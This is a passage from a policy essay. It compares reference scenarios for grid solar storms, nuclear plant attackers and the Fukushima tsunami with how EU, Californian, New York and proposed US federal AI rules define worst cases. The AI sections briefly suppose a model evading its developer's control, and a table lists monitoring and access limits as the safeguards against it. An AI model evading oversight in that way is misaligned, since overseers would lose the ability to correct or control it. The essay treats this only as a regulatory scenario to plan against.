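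Verma and colleagues adapted the model to Virginia. They estimate losses of $145.5 million a day in a 100-year storm and $230.6 million a day in a 250-year storm, with 339,000 to 535,000 people at risk of losing power. They also tested whether operators could limit the damage by temporarily disconnecting part of the grid. Only one of the three methods for choosing which part to disconnect was worth its cost in all 12 storms they simulated. It avoided up to $9.69 million a day in losses, at a cost of about $204,000 each time. These savings depend on the assumption that a damaged transformer takes a year to replace. Like the national study, this one omits voltage collapse, which disconnecting part of a grid could in principle make more or less likely.

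### Swedish and British reference storms

In April 2026, Lanabere and colleagues, one of whom works for the national grid operator, published Sweden's first nationwide test against a 1-in-100-year electric field. They started with the storm of 30 October 2003, which 26 magnetometers in the region recorded. They scaled up the calculated electric field with a separate factor for each region, using a three-dimensional model of the ground. In one version they kept the 2003 magnetic pattern, and in another they assumed that every station recorded the same pattern over time.

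The strongest fields were about 12 V/km, between 55° and 58° magnetic latitude, especially where the ground's conductivity changed sharply. At the peak, around 100 power lines exceeded 100 V. The results cover only line voltages, so they do not show whether transformers would overheat or the grid would collapse.

At those latitudes, on ground like Québec's, NERC's formula gives about 4.5 to 6.3 V/km for the benchmark storm and about 6.7 to 9.5 V/km for the supplemental storm. The Swedish figure is higher than both. Sharp local contrasts in the ground explain some of the difference, and NERC's latitude factor may explain some too.

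Hapgood and colleagues also caution against assuming that danger always rises towards the north. They note that the largest currents in Britain in March 1989 probably occurred at the eastern and western edges of southern England and Wales. They warn that the risk within Britain may increase towards the south, because the aurora intensifies as it moves south. This is consistent with the Los Alamos finding that NERC's formula understates severe storms at middle latitudes.

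The British worst case includes the magnetic change of 5,000 nT per minute and a local electric field above 20 V/km. The experts expect the main spike to last one to five minutes and cover an area a few hundred kilometres across. They say the magnetic figure is broadly consistent with the upper end of a statistical estimate for a 100-year storm. Their choice therefore resembles NERC's more than the phrase "expert judgement" might suggest, since both took a high value from an uncertain range.

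| Source | Peak field (V/km) | What the figure describes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC, benchmark | 8 | Average over 500 km, at 60° on Québec's rock | Mandatory grid assessments |
| NERC, supplemental | 12 | Local peak, at 60° on Québec's rock | Mandatory grid assessments |
| Lanabere and colleagues | About 12 | Highest local peak in Sweden | Research on line voltages |
| Hapgood and colleagues | Above 20 | Local peak in Britain | National risk planning |
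| Oughton and colleagues | About 25 | Highest local peak in the United States | Research on economic losses |

NERC's supplemental storm is at the low end of the local peaks. Some of the spread arises because NERC gives the field for one kind of rock, while the other figures are for the worst location in a whole country. The British figure can also be more severe because it informs national emergency planning and doesn't require any company to buy equipment.

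The British experts publish more about the weaknesses of their own case, recording for each hazard the quality of the evidence and the research that would improve it. Their fourth revised edition, from January 2026, replaced the 2022 edition and takes account of the storms of May and October 2024.

### NERC's review of the benchmark

NERC intended to use the May 2024 storm in a similar way. Its *May 2024 GMD Event Review Plan* (2024) proposed simulating how transformers would heat up in storms like May's. Staff expected the simulations to show how well the existing benchmark represents a 100-year scenario. The workshop slides from that October also include the more direct question of how the storm's peak electric fields and changes over time compared with the benchmark.

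Staff planned to report in early 2025. Olson summarised the results in April 2026, covering operators' preparations, the risk to voltage over wide areas, damage to equipment and the accuracy of GIC models. He announced no change to the benchmark. That month PJM, the grid operator whose territory includes most of Virginia, was starting a new round of assessments under the existing standard, according to its *TPL-007-4* (2026). It planned to ask transmission owners in the second quarter for new data on their substations and transformers.

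The 8 V/km benchmark was still in use a decade after FERC approved it. Utilities with sound models of their local ground can already use them instead of NERC's regional factors, and in places like central Virginia doing so would make the test harder to pass.

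## The attacker and the tsunami that nuclear plants were designed for

A reference scenario can also describe human attackers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has written one for an armed attack on a nuclear power plant, which it calls the design-basis threat. Nuclear plants must also withstand natural hazards. In 2011, the tsunami that hit Fukushima Daiichi in Japan was far higher than the one the plant was designed for. The plant's operator had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could be much higher than the design assumed.

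### The attacker in the regulations

The public description of the attacker takes up about a page of federal regulations. eCFR's *Purpose and scope* requires operators to protect a plant against well-trained people who are "willing to kill or be killed" and know which equipment to destroy. They may attack in one group or several, through one entry point or many. They have automatic weapons, silencers and explosives. An insider may disable alarms for them or join the fighting. Operators must also plan for vehicle bombs on land and water, and for a cyber attack.

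The regulation does not give the number of attackers, the size of the bomb or the exact weapons. NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2005) explains that these details are in "adversary characteristics documents", which contain classified and other protected information.

The secrecy makes sense because attackers who knew how many people a plant's guards had trained to stop could bring more, whereas publishing the strength of the benchmark solar storm has no effect on storms. But it also prevents outsiders from checking the choice. Los Alamos could redo NERC's storm calculation from public data, but nobody without access to the secret documents can judge whether NRC has assumed enough attackers.

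### How NRC revised the attacker after 2001

The threat has been in NRC's regulations since 1979. NRC added a vehicle bomb after the World Trade Center bombing and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear site, both in 1993. In April 2003, in response to the attacks of September 2001, it increased the number of attackers, expanded the list of weapons and enlarged the bomb. It sent the details to operators in confidential orders. A public rule followed in 2007. It covered attacks by land, water and internet, but not by air, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations*.

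In *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how NRC had made the 2003 changes. It reported that NRC's threat specialists had very little intelligence specific to nuclear plants, so they had to generalise from attacks on other targets, mostly abroad. They screened each possible weapon or tactic by asking which groups had used it, how often, against what kind of target, and whether the country where it was used was stable or at war.

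The number of attackers they recommended falls within the size range of most known terrorist cells. They considered a larger number but rejected it because a bigger group would be more likely to be caught before it struck. They also reasoned that several cells, like the four coordinated teams of September 2001, would not necessarily all attack the same plant. That assumption matters a lot because guards who can stop one team may not be able to stop four. Intelligence officials told GAO they had nothing that contradicted NRC's reading, but stressed how uncertain the size of an attack was.

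The method does not produce a return period. It is closest to the British "reasonable worst case", and it uses past attacks to judge what is plausible.

### Industry influence on the threat

In January 2003 NRC sent a draft of the new threat to the industry, other agencies and state governments. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, to several weapons and to the violent insider. Some of its objections were about likelihood and others about cost. NEI said defending against one of the weapons would cost $1 million to $7 million per site at first, and up to $2 million a year after that. It pointed out that some sites did not have enough land to keep so large a bomb at a safe distance.

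NRC's staff then reduced the bomb to the size NEI had proposed and dropped some of the weapons. They kept the insider and one weapon that they described as a staple of terrorist arsenals since the 1970s. The commissioners, who make the final decision by majority vote, removed that weapon and one other. They also reduced the weight each attacker could carry, and added that background checks and other monitoring of employees could make a violent insider less likely.

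GAO called the process "generally logical and well defined", but found that it made NRC appear to have based changes on what the industry thought affordable. It also criticised the commissioners for having no explicit criteria for what a private security force could reasonably defend against. NRC replied that its staff had changed their recommendations after further analysis of the intelligence. NRC had combined this analysis with the industry consultation to save time after September 2001, and planned to separate them in future. It opposed detailed criteria because they would reduce the commissioners' discretion, and said that the commissioners had explained their decisions well enough in their written votes.

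Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, went further in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, saying that the report detailed the industry's "inappropriate influence". GAO had made a narrower, more careful finding, which its evidence supports. The staff could have had good reasons to reduce the assumed bomb size, since attackers had rarely used larger bombs. But the same people assessed the threat and heard the industry's objections at the same time, so nobody can now tell how much the assessment and the objections each contributed to the change.

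The Department of Energy used intelligence similar to NRC's to define the threat to its own facilities at risk of sabotage. It used a similar basis for the number of attackers but listed more weapons. The department pays for its own guards with public money, whereas NRC regulates private companies. That difference may explain part of the gap, though GAO did not try to measure its effect.

Cost is a legitimate reason to limit what operators must do. But if cost also changes the description of the threat, the government loses track of what remains undefended. If the NRC had recorded the larger bomb as plausible and then excused operators from defending against it, other agencies would have known that they had to handle that risk.

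### Where the operator's duty ends

NRC's regulations exempt operators from protecting a plant against an "enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or another person. The exemption dates from 1967, when officials had in mind a possible Cuban attack on a plant in Florida. In 2003 NRC said that private guards could not reasonably defend against everything, and that the federal government had primary responsibility for threats such as an attack from the air. It gave these reasons rather than using the exemption to exclude groups such as al Qaeda.

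Some boundary of this kind is unavoidable, because private guards lack the legal powers of an army. The guards have to stop attackers from destroying the equipment that prevents a release of radiation. The NRC's commissioners also agreed that guards need not "defeat" the attackers, which might require offensive tactics that the law forbids. Companies that build frontier AI have a similar problem in deciding how far to protect their models from foreign intelligence services.

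The boundary between the operators' duty and the government's is less clear for weapons. NEI argued that some weapons were typical of an enemy of the United States and so fell outside the operators' duty, and one commissioner gave the same reason for excluding the two weapons removed in the final vote. The commission had asked its lawyers to set out the factors for such decisions, but they produced an analysis rather than a document for the commissioners to approve. The commission could therefore leave a weapon to the government without a rule for doing so, and without checking that the government was ready to defend against it.

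The NRC relies on aviation authorities to prevent an aircraft attack and on plant operators to limit the damage. Its 2009 security rule required procedures for specific aircraft threats and strategies for fighting large fires, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014). A separate rule requires applicants for new reactor designs to assess the effects of an aircraft crash. The NRC has proposed letting that rule expire in January 2027, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO*.

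### Mock attacks

Unlike the grid's planners, NRC can test its reference scenario on real sites. In a force-on-force inspection, a professional team plays the attackers and tries to reach a "target set", the smallest group of equipment whose destruction would cause a release of radiation. The team may use only the numbers, weapons and tactics in the design-basis threat. After 2001 NRC began holding these inspections every three years instead of every eight, and introduced laser equipment to simulate gunfire. An inspection typically consisted of three mock attacks over three days.

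These tests find problems that a review of documents would probably miss. GAO's auditors watched three inspections and judged one site's ability to defend itself "at best questionable". In another case, the guards may have learned about the planned attack beforehand. By November 2005, the NRC had tested 20 of the 65 sites.

Regulators still learn little from a mock attack about how a plant would fare against an attack stronger than the assumed one. The NRC approved an option to go beyond the design-basis threat in the third exercise, but only for operators who volunteered and had clearly won the first two. This would help show how quickly a defence fails against somewhat stronger attackers, but the volunteers are likely to be the best-defended sites.

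The programme is now shrinking. In February 2026 NRC staff recommended holding two exercises every three years and cutting annual inspection time from 287 hours to between 149 and 170, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). They also wanted to drop the labels "effective" and "ineffective", which they thought encouraged a win-or-lose mentality. In April the commissioners approved a plan that roughly halves the resources for all security inspections. NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) adds that operators will play a larger part in developing the attack scenarios, subject to NRC's approval. Operators know their sites best, which could make the scenarios more realistic, but they also have an interest in passing.

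### The same attacker with an easier test

In June 2026 NRC proposed to change what operators must achieve against the attacker. Operators currently have to prevent significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would let them choose instead to prevent any release of radiation above set dose limits. It would also abolish the minimum of ten armed responders per site, and let operators rely entirely on the police if the commission agrees in advance. A plant would be exempt from most of the physical security rules if its design kept the assumed attacker from causing a release above those limits, even without guards or operators stepping in.

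NRC estimates net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said in NRC's announcement that the existing rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) replied in its *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the aim was simply to save owners money. He objected that guards would no longer have to prevent a release worse than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident's, and that police might arrive late and without the right training.

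A dose limit makes sense for new reactors that may not have a conventional core. For existing plants, it removes a layer of protection, because guards could let attackers damage the core as long as the containment held. The proposal keeps the design-basis threat as the attacker that plants must defend against, so a regulator can lower protection considerably without changing the reference scenario. gHale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* that by late October NRC had completed only one major change to its reactor regulations under the executive order behind the proposal, and that change concerned licensing.

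### The tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built Fukushima Daiichi on Japan's Pacific coast. It cut down the natural bluff and put the main buildings of units 1 to 4 about 10 m above sea level and the plant's seawater cooling pumps at 4 m. The 1966 licence was based on a tsunami of 3.1 m, the height measured at the port of Onahama, about 50 km to the south, after the 1960 Chilean earthquake.

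The assumed tsunami height changed several times. The heights in the table are measured above the local sea-level datum and come from Japan's official inquiries, mainly the interim report of the government's investigation committee (2011).

| Year | Basis | Height (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Wave recorded at Onahama in 1960 | 3.1 |
| 1994 | Review of historical tsunamis | 3.5 |
| 2002 | Method of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.7 |
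| 2008 | Trial calculation from a government earthquake forecast | 15.7 |
| 2009 | The 2002 method with newer seabed data | 6.1 |
| 2011 | Flood level around units 1 to 4 | 11.5–15.5 |

Analysts using the civil engineers' method took the known past earthquakes off each stretch of coast and varied their details to find the highest wave. No great tsunami earthquake was on record in the deep trench off Fukushima, so they did not place one there. TEPCO responded to the 2002 result with small changes, such as raising a pump motor at unit 6 by 20 cm.

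Later in 2002 a government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, issued a forecast that contradicted this assumption. Its seismologists thought that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2, like the one that devastated the coast further north in 1896, could happen anywhere along the trench. They estimated the chance of one within 30 years at about 20% for the whole trench and 6% for any particular stretch.

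In 2008 TEPCO's engineers applied the forecast to Fukushima. They modeled the 1896 earthquake as if it had struck farther south, on the stretch of trench off the plant. They calculated that the tsunami would reach up to 15.7 m at the southern end of the site and about 10 m directly in front of the reactors' water intakes.

### Why TEPCO did not act

The engineers presented the result to Sakae Muto, a senior executive in the nuclear division, in June 2008. They told him a sea wall would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years. On 31 July Muto decided to ask the civil engineers' society to study the forecast, and to keep using the existing method until the study was finished. TEPCO did not give the 15.7 m figure to the nuclear regulator until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

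Muto told investigators that he had considered the forecast poorly founded. There were some grounds for doubting it, since the forecasters rated their confidence in its probability as fairly low and the government's disaster planners had not adopted it. Japanese courts later acquitted Muto and other executives of criminal negligence, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals in March 2025.

But doubt about the forecast did not justify waiting without protection. A 6% chance in 30 years means roughly one such earthquake every 500 years. Even someone who gave the forecast only a one-in-ten chance of being right should have assumed one about every 5,000 years, twice as often as the 1-in-10,000-year hazards that British plants must withstand. The 15.7 m flood would be somewhat rarer, because the calculation used the worst position for the earthquake. The possibility was still serious enough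 to call for cheaper measures, such as watertight doors, while the society did its study.

The Japanese parliament's independent investigation commission (2012) found that both the regulator and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the buildings could cut off all electricity. The regulator had not published its concerns, and it had accepted the civil engineers' method without checking it. Power companies had been improperly involved in drawing up that method, which made this a more serious conflict of interest than the one GAO found at NRC.

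On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the plant's connection to the grid, and the emergency diesel generators started as planned. About 50 minutes later the largest wave flooded the site and disabled the seawater pumps, the switchgear and all but one of the generators, most of which were in basements. Without power for cooling, the cores of units 1 to 3 melted.

The wave height calculated in 2008 was nearly right, but the calculation was based on the wrong earthquake. The actual earthquake was many times more powerful and broke a much longer section of the trench, and its wave came over the eastern side of the site as well as the southern. Japan's Supreme Court relied on this difference in June 2022 when it ruled that the state was not liable, reasoning that a wall designed from the 2008 result would probably not have kept the water out. One judge dissented, arguing that waterproofing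 the buildings could have prevented the accident. That argument is persuasive because a watertight generator room protects against a wave from any direction, while a wall's layout depends on the details of the forecast.

Two other plants on the same coast survived, Onagawa because it had a large margin and Tokai because its operator acted on a revised scenario in time. At Onagawa, the operator's original tsunami estimate was also about 3 m, but the company had built the plant at 14.8 m. The earthquake lowered the ground there by about a metre, and the wave reached about 13 m. At Tokai, the operator had accepted a new estimate from the local government and was raising the wall around its pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 m. The wave reached 5.4 m, and water came through a part of the wall that workers had not yet sealed, but it disabled only one of three emergency generators.

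### Equipment for events beyond the design basis

After Fukushima, regulators in many countries asked operators to reassess their hazards and to prepare for events worse than the design basis. Japan's new regulator introduced much stricter tsunami standards in 2013 and applied them to existing plants. In the United States, the NRC ordered operators in 2012 to develop emergency strategies and install better instruments in spent fuel pools, and told every operator to recalculate its earthquake and flood hazards (Morgan Lewis, *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident*, 2019).

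The emergency strategies are designed around a failure, whatever its cause. Operators must assume that a plant has lost all its alternating-current power and its normal source of cooling water, and show that they can still keep the fuel cool. They first use installed equipment, then connect portable pumps and generators kept on site, and then bring in more from elsewhere. The same pump can help after a flood, an earthquake or something nobody predicted.

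But portable equipment is useless if the flood destroys it too, so operators still need to know how high to store it. Many of the recalculated hazards were worse than the ones the plants had been built for. According to Power Magazine, NRC told 33 plants to carry out detailed risk assessments because of their recalculated earthquake hazards alone. NRC's staff wanted a permanent rule that would make operators protect the equipment against the recalculated hazards. In January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement, and NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) made the remaining measures permanent.

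The majority wanted to deal with the new hazards site by site, and NRC directed its staff to use existing procedures to decide whether any licence needed to change. Stephen Burns, one of the two dissenters, said the vote would "significantly weaken" the agency's most enduring response to Fukushima, according to Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule*. UCS complained in *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation* (2019) that plants would still be held to hazard estimates made decades earlier with obsolete methods.

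A site-by-site review can fit the remedy to each plant, and much of the work was already under way. But TEPCO, too, had a new estimate that no rule required it to act on. The Burns position guards better against a repeat because it attaches a definite consequence to a revised estimate.

### Fixed scenarios and probabilistic risk assessment

Fukushima is often used as an argument against fixed reference scenarios in general. Once a plant has passed its test, the operator has little reason to ask what a slightly more severe event would do. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2015 report on the accident blamed a widespread assumption in Japan that the plants were so safe that such an accident was inconceivable. At Fukushima Daiichi, the main buildings would have stayed dry in a tsunami of up to 10 m, but a wave a few metres higher disabled nearly all the electrical equipment at once. Engineers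 call such a sudden jump in damage a cliff edge, and a test at 6.1 m could not reveal it.

With a fixed scenario, an operator knows what to build and an inspector can tell whether it has been built, while a general duty to be safe against tsunamis would leave them arguing about each wall. A fixed scenario also provides a figure that new evidence can contradict. The 15.7 m result was alarming because the plant's official figure was about 6 m. But Japan had no rule that forced TEPCO to report such a result promptly and take temporary precautions.

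The main alternative is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which NRC's Reactor Safety Study first applied to whole nuclear plants in 1975. It considers many possible events, estimates how often each occurs and how likely it is to damage the core, and adds up the results. For tsunamis,

frequency of core damage = Σ (frequency of waves in a height range × chance that such a wave damages the core)

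Suppose waves of 6 to 10 m hit a plant once in 1,000 years and have a 5% chance of damaging its core, while higher waves hit once in 10,000 years and have a 90% chance. The total chance of core damage is 0.00005 + 0.00009 = 0.00014 a year, or about once in 7,000 years. If watertight doors reduce the 90% to 20%, the total halves to 0.00007. The plant would pass a test against a 6 m wave with or without the doors.

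PRA can therefore identify a cliff edge and show which measure helps most, but it requires frequencies for events that nobody has recorded. If waves above 10 m came once in 1,000 years instead of once in 10,000, the invented plant without the doors would suffer core damage about once in 1,050 years. Such frequencies are as hard to estimate as those of the most extreme solar storms. They can also be abused. The parliamentary commission found that TEPCO had used a biased probability calculation to justify ignoring tsunami protection.

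The two methods work best together, with a fixed scenario to set what operators must build and a PRA to look for weaknesses to milder or more severe events. NRC already combines them for earthquakes, and in 2026 it proposed defining design-basis events by how often they start, according to NRC slides. This would make it easier to justify which floods and equipment failures a plant must be designed for. It would not work for armed attacks, because their frequency depends on the attackers' intentions and on how well they think the plant is defended. An assessment can instead assume an attack happens and estimate the chance that the guards would stop it, which is roughly what a mock attack measures.

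## What AI laws say about the worst case

Grid regulators define the storm that companies must withstand, and nuclear regulators define the attackers. The AI laws in force in December 2026 mostly just name kinds of harm. California's law gives a number of deaths, but the developer decides what attack its safeguards must stop and what test result is good enough.

### The European Code of Practice

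The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models. They must evaluate each model, assess and reduce its "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026.

The Act gives little detail on how to carry out the duties, so the Commission appointed independent experts to write the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety and security chapter. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs call the code a voluntary tool, but a company that doesn't sign it still has to comply with the Act in some other way.

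The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

For each of these, and for any other systemic risk it identifies, the company must develop "systemic risk scenarios". No other AI rule in force comes as close to requiring a reference scenario. However, the Code requires only an appropriate number of scenarios at an appropriate level of detail. It doesn't specify the attacker's skill and equipment or the length of the attack.

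According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the company then has to work out how each scenario might unfold, estimate its probability and severity, and compare the result with criteria fixed in advance. These criteria are usually tiers of model ability, which the company writes itself. They must be measurable, and at least one tier must lie beyond what the model can currently do. The company must also allow a safety margin, but the Code, like the old US criteria for earthquakes and floods at nuclear plants, gives no formula for its size.

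The Code has two requirements about attackers. First, the company must state which threat actors its security is meant to stop. The list must include insiders and non-state outsiders, and the company decides whether to add foreign intelligence services. Second, testers evaluating the model must try to draw out its dangerous abilities about as skilfully as realistic misusers could, and the company judges what is realistic.

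METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a template, based mainly on the Code, for a company's safety framework. It has sections for identifying risks, deciding whether they are acceptable and choosing security measures. Some sections contain example wording, and others are placeholders for the developer to fill in. The template helps companies cover the same topics, but two companies using it could still assume very different attackers.

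The Commission has some power over those choices. Signatories send their frameworks and a report on each model to its AI Office, so officials can compare companies' scenarios. Under the Act, the Commission can also run its own evaluation of a model and require the company to restrict or withdraw it. It could use these powers to push companies towards similar scenarios, and European standards bodies could eventually write a common one. The public would find the scenarios harder to check, because the Code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

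### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States and a milder successor to SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

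The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) centers on "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyber attack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

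The three routes narrow the definition but leave odd gaps. The law covers a model that attacks a power company's computers on its own initiative. If a criminal directs the model at every step and causes the same damage, its wording doesn't clearly apply, because a human was overseeing the attack and the clause on weapons doesn't mention cyber weapons.

A developer's framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, applies safeguards, and protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The law doesn't set the thresholds. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer breaks its own framework. This makes the company's promises enforceable, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. The equivalent for the power grid would have been FERC letting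 each utility choose its own benchmark storm and fining those that failed to prepare for it.

The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards. So if a standards body wrote a common reference scenario, California developers would have to say what they did with it, even without a change in the law.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a stricter version, which defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage, and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. Later amendments removed that ban and brought the act close to California's law, so it now requires developers to publish frameworks and sets the threshold at 50 people. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares both state laws with the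 Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, and notes that the state laws count only harm from a single incident, while the federal draft did not have this limit.

That difference could matter a great deal for cybercrime. Suppose a model carried out 10,000 separate thefts of $200,000 each without supervision. The losses would total $2 billion, but they would meet the state thresholds only if a court treated the whole campaign as one incident.

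### Why fifty deaths is not a reference scenario

A harm threshold specifies which outcomes a law covers, while a reference scenario describes the event that safeguards must withstand. The grid standard sets both the outcome to avoid, cascading failure, and the event to withstand, a storm of 8 V/km. A utility told only to avoid cascading failure wouldn't know whether to prepare for a storm of 4 V/km or 20 V/km.

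Three very different events could each kill more than 50 people with a model's help:

| Event | Safeguards that might stop it | Safeguards that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with no scientific training uses an ordinary account to plan a biological attack | Refusals, filters, account bans | Locks on the servers that hold the weights |
| An employee copies the weights and sells them to an armed group | Access controls, checks on staff | Filters, which the buyer can remove |
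| A model evades its developer's control with nobody directing it | Monitoring, limits on what it can access | Checks on customers' identities |

A developer could build excellent filters, leave its weights poorly protected, and still say truthfully that it works to prevent incidents with more than 50 deaths. The laws require its framework to cover both misuse and security, but the "cybersecurity practices" it describes could be enough to stop an intelligence service or only an amateur hacker.

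The amendment to New York's law shows the same problem. Lowering the threshold from 100 people to 50 widens the set of events the law covers but hardly changes what a developer should build. A filter that stops an untrained person from getting help with a weapon works equally well whether the weapon would have killed 60 people or 120. By contrast, when critics of the solar storm benchmark asked for 20 V/km instead of 8, engineers could calculate how much hotter each transformer would get.

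The number of deaths also depends on many things a developer can't influence, such as the weather, how crowded a place is and how quickly doctors recognise an illness. The same help to the same attacker could lead to three deaths or 300. An evaluator can test whether a person with a given level of skill and amount of time gets further with the model than without it, but can't count deaths before they happen.

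Harm thresholds also don't specify how unlikely the harm must be; California's "foreseeable and material" standard, for example, gives no probability. A developer that puts the chance of such an incident at one in 1,000 a year might call it immaterial, and a regulator might disagree, but neither could cite an agreed figure like the 1-in-100-year storm. A regulator can avoid this problem by assuming that the attack takes place, as the NRC does for nuclear plants.

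For biological misuse, a reference scenario might assume an attacker with a biology degree but no laboratory experience, who has six months, several accounts and knowledge of every published way to get around a model's filters. To pass, the safeguards might have to block 95% of such attackers' attempts at a fixed set of tasks. These numbers are invented, and experts could reasonably argue for others. But they would give the two sides specific assumptions to debate, and a tester could recruit people to play the attacker.

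Harm thresholds are still useful. They keep trivial accidents out of the reporting system and define when a government may use emergency powers. They can also help a regulator choose scenarios, since an attack that could never cause serious harm isn't worth designing for.

### The federal proposals

The US Congress has passed no comparable law. In early August 2026 the Trump administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for frontier developers but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, publishes at least a general description of the attacker it assumes.

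*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would give federal oversight a legal basis. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

**The FRONTIER Act** prescribes the least. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. Trahan has since released a revised version without Obernolte's formal support. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verification organisations to assess developers.

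The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes in detail how such a system could work. Its harm threshold is almost the same as California's but also covers help with cyber weapons. It counts only assistance "that is not publicly available", which is close to the idea of uplift, or how much a model adds to what a person could do with other resources. Developers identify their own risk thresholds. Each verifier proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies for a licence, and the regulator must find the plan adequate.

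Two verifiers could therefore test the same kind of model against different attackers. Developers would choose their own verifier and might prefer a lenient one. The bill offers some protection against this because a verifier could lose its licence if models it approved proved unsafe or its methods became obsolete. The regulator would also set minimum requirements for assessments and could take advice from expert panels on particular risks. It could include a common reference scenario in those requirements, but the bill doesn't oblige it to.

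Unusually, the July text does contain a pass mark. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This test would require very little of the developer of a valuable model. Suppose a model brings $20 billion of benefits a year and has a 2% chance each year of contributing to a disaster that costs $50 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, so the model passes easily. A $10 million safeguard that halved the risk would save an expected $500 million a year, yet the test wouldn't require it. A power grid with no protection against solar storms would also pass, because electricity is worth far more than the expected damage.

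The July version's power to block a model depends on an "imminent" catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that finds such a risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could suspend the model provisionally for 45 days, then for 90 days at a time, and would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. This resembles a grid operator's power to disconnect lines as a solar storm arrives, which is worth having but doesn't set a standard for how strong the grid must be.

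**The MONITOR Act**, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would go further by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It also uses independent verifiers. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect turn the administration's current practice into law. A licensing body has to decide what applicants must prove, so it has good reason to settle on common scenarios. It could instead judge each application separately, but developers would then have to infer the standard from earlier decisions.

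**The SAFE AI Act** is the most direct route to a common scenario. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft on 2 December, and Maloy is its only Republican backer. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. The models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three bills.

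A government that writes the standards and runs the tests will find it hard to avoid choosing what kind of attacker to test against, because its evaluators have to act as one. The standards could still be vague. A binding government rule that safeguards must be "robust" would leave each evaluator to decide what that meant.

The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require limits on how fast a developer's models improve. Such limits would give everyone more time to prepare for a threat without defining it.

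Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too slow. NERC's team also had 18 months to write its first storm standard, and it had far more data than AI regulators have. AI regulators could start with a provisional scenario and revise it, as FERC did.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who tests | Can the government block a model? | Where a common scenario could come from |
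|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | In force | Developer, often with outside evaluators | Yes | Commission guidance or European standards |
| SB 53 | In force | Developer | No | National or international standards |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Developer | No | National or international standards |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Independent verifiers | Yes | Minimum requirements for assessments (July text) |
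| MONITOR Act | Bill | Independent verifiers | Yes, by refusing approval | Conditions for approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators | Yes | Government safety standards |

Nor could these laws borrow a scenario from the Paris Call, an international declaration of November 2026, which set no common risk limits.

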